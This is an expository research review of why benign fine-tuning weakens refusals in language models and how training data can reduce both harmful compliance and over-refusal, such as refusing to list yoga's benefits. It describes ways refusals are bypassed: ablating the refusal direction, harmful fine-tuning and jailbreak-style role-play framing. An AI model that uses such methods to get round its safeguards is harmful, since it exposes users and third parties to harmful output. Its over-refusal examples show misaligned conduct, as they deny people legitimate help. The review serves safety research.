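A fine-tuned model that explains how to rob a bank may no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still tell them apart but refuse less. The refusal rate would be the same in both cases, but the first model has to learn the distinction again, while the second only has to relearn to refuse requests it recognizes as harmful. Losing the distinction would be a form of the forgetting that Qi and colleagues suggested but didn't test.

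### Separate directions for harm and refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. At each layer $l$, they subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones:

$$r^{(l)} = \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

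"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" describes a vector, called the refusal direction, that represents the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The researchers measured activations at the chat template's tokens after the user's message, then chose the layer and token where the vector had the strongest effect on refusals. Removing the vector largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

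A single direction may not account for every refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those caused by missing information or a lack of ability, and finds a different direction for each. However, steering a model along any of these directions produced nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

Because an aligned model usually refuses harmful requests, the refusal direction could also represent harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the user's instruction, the model's state for answered harmful requests was closer to its state for other harmful requests. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins, it was closer to the state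 for harmless requests that the model answers. The state therefore reflects mainly harmfulness at the end of the request and mainly refusal at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

Zhao and colleagues then gave the model harmless instructions, each followed by a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes, while adding the refusal direction usually didn't. Later work only partly confirms this. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 in the reasoning model GPT-OSS. In Qwen2.5-14B, the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the answers, but in Llama-3.1-8B, an apparent effect disappeared in a stricter test that used random vectors as a control.

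Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, which barely changed the harmfulness signal. This suggests that the models still distinguished harmful instructions from harmless ones. However, the training data were harmful, and benign data might have a different effect.

### Frozen probes in 138 fine-tuned models

Cao and colleagues ran the corresponding test for benign fine-tuning. In each aligned model, they trained linear probes (small classifiers that predict a property of a text from the model's representation of it) to separate 432 harmful requests from 432 harmless ones, with one probe per layer at each of the two tokens. They then applied the frozen probes to the fine-tuned models, using 288 other requests of each kind. This shows whether the aligned model's way of storing the information still works after fine-tuning. New probes would not show this, because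 they could find the information even if fine-tuning had moved it elsewhere.

The main experiment consisted of 105 LoRA runs, covering seven chat models, five datasets and three random seeds. The other 33 models came from LoRA runs on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token, and from full fine-tuning of two of the seven. A fine-tune counted as weakening refusal if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points. Each dataset had 21 runs in the main experiment. Alpaca weakened refusal in all of them, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, in 15. Medical exam questions weakened it in none, and GSM8K's mathematics problems weakened it only in OLMo-2-13B, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points.

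The probes still separated harmful requests from harmless ones at the request's last token in all 138 models. Their AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request gets a higher score than a random harmless one, was at least 0.9987. These models included one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

Because AUROC was so close to its maximum of 1, Cao and colleagues also measured how far apart the two groups of scores were:

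$$d' = \frac{\text{mean harmful score} - \text{mean harmless score}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}.$$

They divided $d'$ in the fine-tuned model by $d'$ in the aligned model. A result of 1 means that the separation is unchanged. These are the median results for several probes and sets of requests:

| Measurement | Request's last token, refusal weakened | Request's last token, refusal held | Template's last token, refusal weakened | Template's last token, refusal held |
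|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe, main requests | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| New probe trained on each fine-tuned model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen probe, requests of equal length | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Frozen probe, XSTest pairs | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Frozen probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Control: frozen probe for the request's length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

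At the template's last token, models whose refusals had weakened retained only 38% of the separation, while models whose refusals had held retained 87%. Across all 138 models, those with larger increases in harmful compliance tended to retain less of the separation at that token (rank correlation −0.87).

Even at this token, the probe ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.981). This is possible even when the gap between the two groups' scores shrinks a lot. If the scores are normally distributed with means 8 standard deviations apart, shrinking the gap to 38% of its original size leaves 3.04 standard deviations and an AUROC of about 0.98. But if only the harmful scores moved, their average is now below a threshold set halfway along the original gap. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which the harmful requests had moved towards the harmless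 side, the harmless ones had stayed where they were, and the aligned model's threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that ranking survived harmful fine-tuning better than the threshold did.

Requests can be scored on a scale where the aligned model's average harmless request is 0 and its average harmful request is 1. At the template's last token, the request about robbing a bank fell from 1.02 to 0.52 after training on Alpaca. After training on GSM8K it scored 1.01, and the model still refused. The requests that fine-tuned models answered had generally moved further toward the harmless average than those they refused, with median scores of 0.39 and 0.62. The aligned model's scores were poor predictors of which requests the fine-tuned models would answer, so those requests weren't simply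 borderline from the start.

The shift also came early. In a subset of LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusals, the median separation had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, close to its final 0.45. By then, harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that models forget what is harmful. They don't show that the shift causes the loss of refusals, and Cao and colleagues don't claim that it does. Fine-tuning changes the model's activations at this token anyway, because the model computes the first word of every answer there. Even the probe for request length, which is unrelated to harm, lost separation. But the harmfulness probe's separation tracked refusals much more closely than the length probe's.

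A probe also shows only what information is present, not whether the model uses it. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that post-training makes models write refusals more strongly without consistently making harmfulness easier to detect. If the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts comes mostly from pretraining, it isn't surprising that a short fine-tune on harmless data leaves it intact.

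### Were the harmless requests close to the harmful ones?

The harmless requests in the main test were ordinary prompts from Dolly and Alpaca, so the probes had an easier task than distinguishing the filing-cabinet break-in from its legal counterpart. Some of their near-perfect accuracy also came from differences between the sources of the harmful and harmless requests. When Cao and colleagues used harmful requests from other collections, the aligned models' probes separated these from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.96, and from OR-Bench's hard subset with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.93.

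The results on that subset support the division between the two tokens. In the aligned models, the probe at the template's last token flagged 47% to 83% of these harmless prompts, which chat models often refuse. The probe at the request's last token flagged only 1% to 6% of them, but it also missed 49% to 73% of the new harmful requests.

XSTest's lookalike pairs provide the closest comparison after fine-tuning. At the request's last token, the separation between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes was almost intact. At the template's last token, it fell to 0.80, a much smaller drop than in the main test. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, it was slightly higher in the runs that weakened refusal than in those that didn't. Perhaps the harmful prompts and their lookalikes both moved towards the harmless side, which would preserve the distance between them while making the model less likely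 to refuse either.

Cao and colleagues also chose the training datasets by type of task, not by how much they overlap with harmful requests. The experiment therefore can't show whether training on the harmless half of a contrast pair blurs the distinction between the two halves. Average separation could stay near 1 even if a few close pairs merged.

### Fisher information and the last layer

Two other accounts concern the weights instead of the activations. They use Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's answers are to small changes in its weights. For a prompt $x_i$ with answer $y_i$, let $g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$ be the gradient of the answer's log-probability. Guo and colleagues estimate the Fisher matrix from $N$ examples as

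$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^\top.$$

A small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights changes the log-probability of answer $i$ by about $g_i\cdot\Delta\theta$, so

$$\Delta\theta^\top \hat F\,\Delta\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(g_i\cdot\Delta\theta)^2$$

is roughly the average squared change. The eigenvectors of $\hat F$ are directions in weight space, and their eigenvalues show how sensitive the answers are to movement along them. If one eigenvalue is 10 and another is 0.1, the same small step has 100 times as much effect on this average along the sensitive direction. The squares remove the sign, though, so a step that makes refusals more likely counts as much as one that makes them less likely. The gradient inner product used in the first-order theory keeps the sign.

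Guo and colleagues calculated the matrix separately for each block of weights, first with refusals of 100 harmful prompts and then with answers to 100 science questions. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science answers. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 72% and 22%. They conclude that safety depends on fewer directions than knowledge does. But refusals resemble each other much more than science answers do. Chen, Hao and colleagues found that using refusals as the answers to harmless prompts nearly doubled the concentration of those prompts' gradients, so the wording of refusals may explain part of the difference.

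Extra refusal training then lowered the largest eigenvalues about 100-fold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, they fell further in the middle layers but rose in the last ones. In the last layer, the largest eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with about 1.2-fold for science answers in a separate model trained on science questions. These figures are for the matrix that produces the output of the layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately. Guo and colleagues call the increase sharpening. They think the model still represents harmful requests as harmful, but that fine-tuning disrupts the route from that representation to a refusal.

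The sharpening could also be a result of lost refusals. The gradient of a refusal's log-probability is small when the model assigns the refusal a high probability and larger when it doesn't. Refusal training should therefore flatten the Fisher matrix, and anything that makes refusals less likely should sharpen it again. This effect doesn't explain why the middle layers became flatter after fine-tuning, so the location of the change may still be informative.

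### Patching and recovery

Guo and colleagues tested the route more directly with activation patching. They ran the aligned and fine-tuned models on the same harmful prompt and, at the point where the answer begins, copied the state after one layer from one model to the other. They then measured the margin between the strongest refusal token and the strongest compliance token. Copying the aligned model's last-layer state into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the aligned model's refusal margin. Copying in the other direction made the aligned model favour compliance.

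Copying the last layer's state should restore the refusal wherever the damage began, so a restored refusal doesn't show that the damage arose in that layer. After the last layer, the model only normalises the state and converts it to token scores, which means the copy replaces almost everything that determines the next token. Lee and colleagues therefore treat the effect of a last-layer patch as the ceiling. In Llama-3.1-8B, after harmful fine-tuning, a patch about halfway through the network recovered half of that ceiling.

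A second experiment gives better evidence on whether the refusal signal survives. Guo and colleagues converted the states after earlier layers into token scores. In the fine-tuned model, refusal-token scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but compliance-token scores rose earlier and further.

The damage was also easy to reverse. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, training on 10 safety examples brought harmful compliance on HEx-PHI back to 0%. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting the answer with an apology also reduced compliance without further training, from 85.7% to 34.9% in a model trained with 256 extra refusal examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in one trained with about 10,000.

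Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the representations of harm survived. The apology is weak evidence, because a model that has begun to apologise may continue refusing whatever the request was. Retraining on a handful of refusals could restore the old distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but it could also create a general tendency to refuse, as training on harmful prompts alone did in Wolf and colleagues' control run. Guo and colleagues tested the recovered models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, not on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The frozen probes are better evidence that the distinction survives.

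They also tried to limit the sharpening with LoRA and with ASAM, a training method that favours flat regions of the loss. These are the harmful compliance rates for Llama-3.1-8B with about 10,000 extra refusal examples:

| Training method | 100 Alpaca examples | 5,000 Alpaca examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| ASAM | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% |

Both methods helped, but they helped less with LoRA as the dataset grew. They also preserved more of the model's general knowledge, so they may protect refusals by changing the model less.

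### How an update could drift towards refusals

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from a puzzle: if refusals depend on only a few directions in weight space, an unrelated update should almost always change the weights very little along them. A random direction in $n$ dimensions has on average $d/n$ of its squared length in any given set of $d$ directions. For 10 sensitive directions and a billion weights, that is one part in 100 million.

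They argue that training can start out harmless and then curve towards the sensitive directions, under circumstances they call the Alignment Instability Condition. It requires that a few directions account for almost all the sensitivity, that the first fine-tuning gradient barely overlaps with them, and that the gradient turns towards them as training proceeds.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned weights $\theta^*$, and let $\nabla g$ be its matrix of derivatives. If the weights follow the negative gradient continuously for a time $t$, then

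$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -tg + \frac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)g + O(t^3).$$

The first term barely touches the sensitive directions, but the second can have a large component along them. If $P$ projects onto those directions, $F$ is the Fisher matrix for the safe answers, $\varepsilon$ limits the initial overlap and $\gamma$ is the minimum strength of the turn, then

$$\lVert F^{1/2}P(\theta(t)-\theta^*)\rVert \ge \frac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \varepsilon t - O(t^3).$$

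The loss of alignment, measured as divergence from the aligned model's answers, grows as half the square of this quantity, so its leading term is $\gamma^2t^4/8$. Springer and colleagues call this a quartic law and argue that it explains why safety seems to fail suddenly, because doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16.

The theorems as stated don't quite establish this law. Their estimate of the alignment loss has an error of order $\lVert\theta(t)-\theta^*\rVert^3$. The weights move a distance roughly proportional to $t$, so the error is of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. The drift bound is also useless before about $t = 2\varepsilon/\gamma$, because until then the $\varepsilon t$ term cancels the gain.

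It is also unknown whether real fine-tuning meets the theorem's condition. Springer and colleagues confirmed that a few directions dominate the sensitivity, but they did not measure how the gradient turns because that took too much computation. The theorem shows how harmless-looking updates could affect refusals, but it does not show that benign fine-tuning always damages them.

### The Overlap Score

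To test their account, Springer and colleagues defined an Overlap Score for a matrix of weight changes $\Delta W$:

$$\text{OS} = (R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W))^\top F\,(R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)).$$

Here $\mathrm{vec}$ turns the matrix into one long vector, $R$ is a random projection that shortens it to 4,096 numbers, and $F$ is the Fisher matrix for 100 safe answers after the same projection. A high score means fine-tuning moved the weights in directions that the safe answers are sensitive to.

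They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had a judge grade replies to AdvBench requests from 1 to 5:

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| SAMSum | 1.10 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 2.15 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.31 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 2.92 |
| 100 random GSM8K examples | 1.10 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 3.42 |
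| 100 Alpaca examples chosen by gradient matching | 1.18 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 3.68 |
| Risky financial advice | 4.71 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 3.78 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.46 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 3.86 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.89 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 3.98 |

With full fine-tuning, the Overlap Score was higher for bad advice and openly harmful data than for ordinary benign data. But it didn't clearly distinguish the ordinary sets from the Alpaca examples chosen by He and colleagues' gradient-matching method. That is its most important failure for benign fine-tuning, because those examples were the most damaging of the truly harmless sets. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random projection was too noisy or that Alpaca is too varied.

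With LoRA, the score no longer clearly tracked harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, so the Fisher matrix from before training becomes less relevant. They also suggest that the missing second-order term matters more for LoRA, but they tested neither explanation.

They present the score as a way to assess risk before a model is deployed. It can be computed without generating and grading answers, but it uses the weight changes, so a firm has to fine-tune the model first. The score is also quadratic, so it gives the same value to an update and its exact opposite, even if one weakens refusals and the other strengthens them.

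The paper also states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but the table has two exceptions. With LoRA, Llama's harmfulness score was 1.10 after fine-tuning on either SAMSum or GSM8K, below its starting score of 1.11.

### Where the accounts conflict

In all three accounts, harmless data can weaken refusals without making the model forget what harm is. The accounts differ on where the change takes place. Guo and colleagues place it mainly in the last layer. Cao and colleagues found that models with weakened refusals began to differ from the others 30% to 69% of the way through the network, and in five of the eight models the difference was visible by the halfway point. These findings are compatible if the change begins in the middle layers and has its full effect only near the output, but not if only the last layer matters.

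Studies differ on whether fine-tuning changes the refusal direction or only how strongly harmful requests activate it. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, recalculated the direction during benign instruction tuning and found that it turned away from the original, most sharply early in training. A training penalty that limited changes along the original direction reduced both the turning and the loss of safety. This is some evidence that the turning contributes to the loss of safety, but stronger penalties also made the model learn its task less well, so part of the protection may come from restricting training in general.

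In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) also conclude that fine-tuning displaces the refusal directions, although their evidence comes from training on ten harmful examples. Cao and colleagues' new probes suggest that both things happen, because they recovered some but not all of the separation that the frozen probes had lost, raising it from 0.38 to 0.67. A recalculated direction can also turn simply because the model no longer refuses many of the harmful prompts used to calculate it.

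The third disagreement concerns the first training steps. Springer and colleagues' theorem applies when the initial gradient has almost no component along the sensitive directions. Yet rankings based on initial gradients predict some of the damage, including in Guo and colleagues' test of low-conflict examples, so some benign data must affect refusals from the start. Another difficulty comes from *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), which found that weight updates from helpful and harmful training share many of their strongest directions, with no separate set for safety. Refusals may still be most sensitive to a few directions, but other abilities may depend on the same ones, in which case blocking updates along them would also interfere with ordinary learning.

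### Overlap in parameters and overlap in prompts

Parameter overlap means that a training update changes weights that refusals rely on. Unlike overlap between prompts, it depends on the answers, the model and the training method as well as the prompts.

The same prompts, and therefore the same overlap with harmful requests, can weaken refusals by very different amounts. In Springer and colleagues' results, fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on the same 100 Alpaca examples gave a harmfulness score of 1.18 with LoRA and 3.70 with full fine-tuning. In Cao and colleagues' main experiment, the same GSM8K problems weakened refusals in one model and left them largely intact in the other six.

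Training data can also affect refusals without sharing a subject with harmful requests, because every example uses the same chat template. The model computes the start of its answer at the template's last token, whether that answer is a refusal, a recipe or a solution to an equation. Training on any kind of answer can therefore change what the model does at that token for all prompts. But the template can't be the only cause, since GSM8K and the medical questions used it too and usually did little damage to refusals. The kind of answer probably matters as well.

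Overlap between prompts could add to this effect by making a fine-tuning update affect some harmful requests more than others. Context confusion seems to work this way, since fine-tuning shifted the representations of matching questions in similar directions. None of these studies measured how much overlap contributes to lost refusals, which would require training on the same kinds of answers with prompts at different distances from harmful requests, then applying frozen probes to the contrast pairs.

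## Choosing training data that keeps harmful and harmless prompts apart

Researchers have recommended both reducing and adding overlap in training data. Hsiung and colleagues concluded that refusals hold up better when the alignment data have little in common with the later task. In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recommend adding safety examples that imitate the task's format and style.

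The two experiments differ in which responses they pair with a shared context. In Hsiung and colleagues' main runs, the second stage of training contained only helpful answers, so it paired any context it shared with the alignment data only with such answers. Eiras and colleagues put refusals and helpful answers with the same format into one dataset, so the format no longer predicts the right response. Overlap may do harm when the shared context always comes with one kind of response and help when it comes with both, because the model must then rely on intent.

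### One label or two

Suppose a model can see only the context of a prompt, such as the office with the filing cabinet. A share $q$ of the training examples with that context have helpful answers and the rest have refusals. The lowest average loss the model can reach on the choice between refusing and answering is

$$H(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q).$$

If every example is a refusal, $q=0$ and the loss can fall to zero using the context alone, so training doesn't push the model to use anything else. If the model uses only the context, the loss can't fall below 0.33 nats at $q=0.1$ or 0.69 nats at $q=0.5$. To lower it further, the model has to use something else that separates the two groups, so even a small share of the second label creates some pressure to do so.

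Even if a model can't separate harmful from harmless prompts by context, it may not learn to separate them by intent. If all the harmful prompts are commands and all the harmless ones are questions, it can use sentence form as another shortcut. Giving the two kinds of prompts different labels also only pushes the model to find a difference, and that push has no effect if training stops before the model fits its data.

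Some earlier results fit this explanation. The harmless examples that Xue and colleagues built from refusal triggers reduced over-refusal more than looser rewordings did, as expected if the second label has to appear in the same context as the first. A result from Hsiung and colleagues fits less well. When they mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data, Llama-2-7B gave fewer harmful replies, but the disadvantage of similar alignment data grew. The added examples may have had too little in common with Alpaca to supply a second label for the shared contexts. A direct test would separately vary the similarity of the alignment data and whether the later data contain refusals in the same contexts, but none of these papers varies both.

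### Pairs with the same topic and different intent

The most direct way to give a context both labels is to write contrast pairs, each with a harmless and a harmful prompt on the same subject. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) built such pairs for political persuasion in *Safety for Whom?*. They imagine an operator, such as a public-sector service, that wants its assistant to refuse to write propaganda but still answer factual questions about the same election. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that the agency's enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation. Many people would consider the second request legitimate too, and the paper describes the boundary as a choice for each operator.

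Without the pairs, a model trained only on refusals can learn to refuse safe prompts too. López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 harmful political prompts, with refusals the model had written when instructed to refuse. Its refusal rate on new harmful political prompts rose from 9.5% to 84.8%. On three sets of harmful requests that weren't limited to politics, the share of unsafe replies fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But the model also refused 74% of the safe XSTest questions, up from 2%, so much of the apparent gain in safety may come from a general tendency to refuse.

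To make the pairs, a language model turned harmful training prompts into harmless ones on the same topic. López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 of these to the training data, roughly one for every six to eight harmful prompts. They used a different loss for each kind of prompt. For harmful prompts, it was the usual cross-entropy on the refusal. For harmless ones, it was the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model,

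$$\sum_t D_{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\ \big|\ p_\theta(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $p_0$ gives the original model's probabilities for the next token, $p_\theta$ gives those of the model in training, and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. In Ren and Sutherland's decomposition, the error term for this loss is $p_\theta - p_0$. It is zero at the start and grows only as refusal training changes the model's answers to harmless prompts. The harmless examples therefore act as an anchor and don't teach a new behaviour. For the same reason, they can't remove over-refusal that the original model already had.

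López-Ávila and colleagues then tested 1,539 new pairs, made from an earlier set of political prompts. They compared mixtures with and without the harmless pair members, first on Qwen3-8B after four passes over the data, then on two models after twelve passes with a slightly different mixture. The second model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was trained to reason before answering:

| Model and training | Harmless side refused | Harmful side refused | Safe XSTest questions refused |
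|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 4 passes | 32.9% → 4.2% | 91.9% → 87.7% | not given |
| Qwen3-8B, 12 passes | 53.0% → 4.6% | 90.6% → 87.8% | 13.2% → 13.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 12 passes | 82.0% → 28.7% | 85.3% → 81.0% | 18.0% → 19.2% |

Training on the harmless prompts from the pairs reduced over-refusal by 29 to 53 percentage points, while refusals of harmful prompts fell by 3 to 4 points. In three Qwen recipes, changing the random seed moved the refusal rate on harmless prompts by at most 6.5 points, so the drop in over-refusal is unlikely to be due to chance.

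The last column supports the idea that the second label has to appear in the right context. The pairs nearly eliminated Qwen's refusals of harmless political prompts but did not reduce its refusals on XSTest, whose questions are mostly about other subjects. For those questions, López-Ávila and colleagues used other data, including a set of general prompts with helpful answers. When Qwen wrote the answers and a classifier checked them, the model refused 5.2% of the XSTest questions after four passes, compared with 15.2% when the answers came from another dataset. The rate of unsafe replies rose modestly.

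Another set contained 11,955 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, in 18 categories such as figures of speech, historical events and words with two meanings. Training on it also reduced refusals on XSTest, but the paper is inconsistent about the effect on unsafe replies. According to the main text, adding this set to the refusal training data lowered the rate of unsafe replies, but a figure caption reports a rise from near zero. The caption is more plausible, because training on refusals alone had left almost no unsafe replies to remove.

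The printed examples also differ in form, since the harmless prompts are questions about facts and the harmful ones are instructions to argue for something. A model could learn the shortcut of refusing instructions to write about politics and answering questions about it. The test pairs come from the same kind of generator, so they wouldn't reveal this. A better test would be an instruction to write a neutral summary of a party's programme.

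### Separating the prompts before refusal training

Lu and colleagues added an extra stage, called contrastive refinement, to push apart the representations of harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them. This stage needs only two groups of prompts, without answers or matched pairs. They used the 250 safe XSTest questions and 500 toxic prompts from a public dialogue dataset.

The training objective, called circle loss, compares the representations at a middle layer. Let $s_n$ be the cosine similarity of a toxic prompt and a lookalike, and $s_p$ that of two prompts from the same group. In its standard form, with margin $m$ and scale $\gamma$, the loss is

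$$\log\Big[1+\sum_{n} e^{\gamma\,[s_n+m]_+(s_n-m)}\ \sum_{p} e^{-\gamma\,[1+m-s_p]_+(s_p-1+m)}\Big],$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Lowering the loss pushes the groups apart and pulls each group together. With Lu and colleagues' settings ($m=0.25$, $\gamma=16$), a toxic prompt and a lookalike with a cosine of 0.9 contribute about 156,000 to the first sum, while a pair with a cosine of 0.1 contributes 0.43. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model finds hardest to tell apart. Lu and colleagues froze all the layers after the chosen one, because their bound on the kernel is tightest when those layers don't change. A small extra term keeps the model able to predict ordinary text.

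Ordinary refusal training then follows. A second comparison is useful for the two-label explanation, because it skips the contrastive stage and simply adds the XSTest questions, with answers, to the ordinary training data:

| Model | OR-Bench prompts answered: ordinary training | With lookalikes added | With contrastive stage | Safe replies to harmful prompts: ordinary training | With lookalikes added | With contrastive stage |
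|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% | 72% | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% | 91% |

Adding harmless lookalikes to ordinary training helped only Qwen2.5-7B. This counts against the simplest version of the two-label explanation, in which any harmless lookalikes would help. The XSTest questions and the toxic prompts come from different sources, so many contexts in the toxic prompts still had only one label. Xue and colleagues' 248 examples were more effective, perhaps because they came from the same harmful prompts that the model was learning to refuse and weren't diluted with Alpaca examples.

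But a poor match can't be the whole reason. After training on the XSTest questions with answers, the three models still refused 16% to 26% of those same questions. They had not fitted their training data, so training had not fully separated the two groups. The few hundred lookalikes may have contributed too little to the loss because the mixture also contained 20,000 ordinary examples. The contrastive stage avoids this problem because it trains only on lookalikes.

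During the refusal training that followed the contrastive stage, Qwen2.5-1.5B became more likely to refuse XSTest's harmful prompts but not its safe ones. Both come from XSTest and are worded alike, so the model must have learned more than which dataset a prompt came from. Source was also a possible shortcut in the contrastive stage, where each group of prompts came from a single dataset.

The method somewhat reduces general ability. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a set of elementary science questions fell from 45% to 39%. A judge preferred the contrastively trained model's answers to the ordinary model's in about 46% of comparisons for both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and in 52% for the smallest model.

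### Harmless prompts framed like attacks

Some people wrap requests in role-play or hypothetical stories to get around a model's refusals, but many do so for harmless reasons. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) tests what happens when a model trains on only the harmful prompts of this kind.

They took 5,000 harmful prompts with such framing from WildJailbreak, a public dataset, and sampled 64 replies to each from the model they wanted to train. Three classifiers voted on whether each reply was harmful. A prompt's hardness is the share of its replies that were harmful. They dropped prompts that never produced a harmful reply, because the model would learn nothing from them, and those that always did, because there was no safe reply to train on. This left 2,388 prompts for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 2,488 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They paired each prompt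 with one of the model's own safe replies.

The main comparison trains on the hardest half of these prompts, or on a random half. A second version alternates the same harmful prompts with an equal number of harmless prompts that have the same kind of framing, paired with replies in which the model had not refused. A control trains on plain harmless prompts only. All the training used LoRA and a single pass. These are the results on WildJailbreak's test prompts and on plain harmless prompts from another dataset:

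| Training data | Harmful compliance, 8B | Attack-like harmless refused, 8B | Plain harmless refused, 8B | Harmful compliance, 3B | Attack-like harmless refused, 3B | Plain harmless refused, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Plain harmless only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
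| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

With one label, the framing alone made the models refuse most harmless prompts of this kind. The control shows that fine-tuning in general did not cause most of the rise. With both labels, refusals of attack-like harmless prompts fell by 24 to 49 points in the table, while harmful compliance rose by 2 to 6 points. The harmful examples and their order were the same in both versions, so the added harmless examples must have caused the change.

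Even with the remedy, the smaller model refused more than half of the attack-like harmless prompts, up from 14% before training. One pass over the data may not be enough, since even the toy model needed several rounds before it relied mainly on intent. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the smaller model also has less capacity to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

They argue that the harmless examples have to look like attacks, because those are the harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. Their experiment doesn't test this because it never mixes harmful prompts with plain harmless ones, which might have helped as much. Refusals of plain harmless prompts also fell by more than half in the mixed runs, which suggests that part of the benefit came from reducing a general tendency to refuse.

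In the mixed runs, choosing the hardest prompts led to less harmful compliance but more over-refusal than choosing at random. The hardest prompts are those on which the model fails most often, so training it to refuse them requires a larger change. By the error-term argument, this training should also have more effect on similar prompts, including harmless ones.

### Safety examples in the format of the task

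A firm that fine-tunes a finished model has the one-label problem in reverse, because its data contain only helpful answers. Eiras and colleagues studied tasks with a clear right answer, such as multiple-choice questions. In datasets for these tasks, every example may have the same format, and the model always answers. When the researchers varied the structure of such datasets, some versions made the model much more dangerous, even though the data looked harmless and the model still performed the task reasonably well.

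Their remedy is to mix in safety data that mimic the task format and prompting style of the user's data, so that the format occurs with both refusals and answers. They report that this restored safety better than existing methods, with similar task performance. The two-label explanation implies that the task examples matter too, because the model might start to refuse the task if the matching format occurred only in refusals.

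Safety examples can give less protection when their format doesn't match that of the harmful prompts. Lyu and colleagues showed this with harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. Their training data contained mainly answers to prompts in that format, and safety examples written as short, direct requests gave much less protection against the disguised requests.

### Replaying the model's own alignment data

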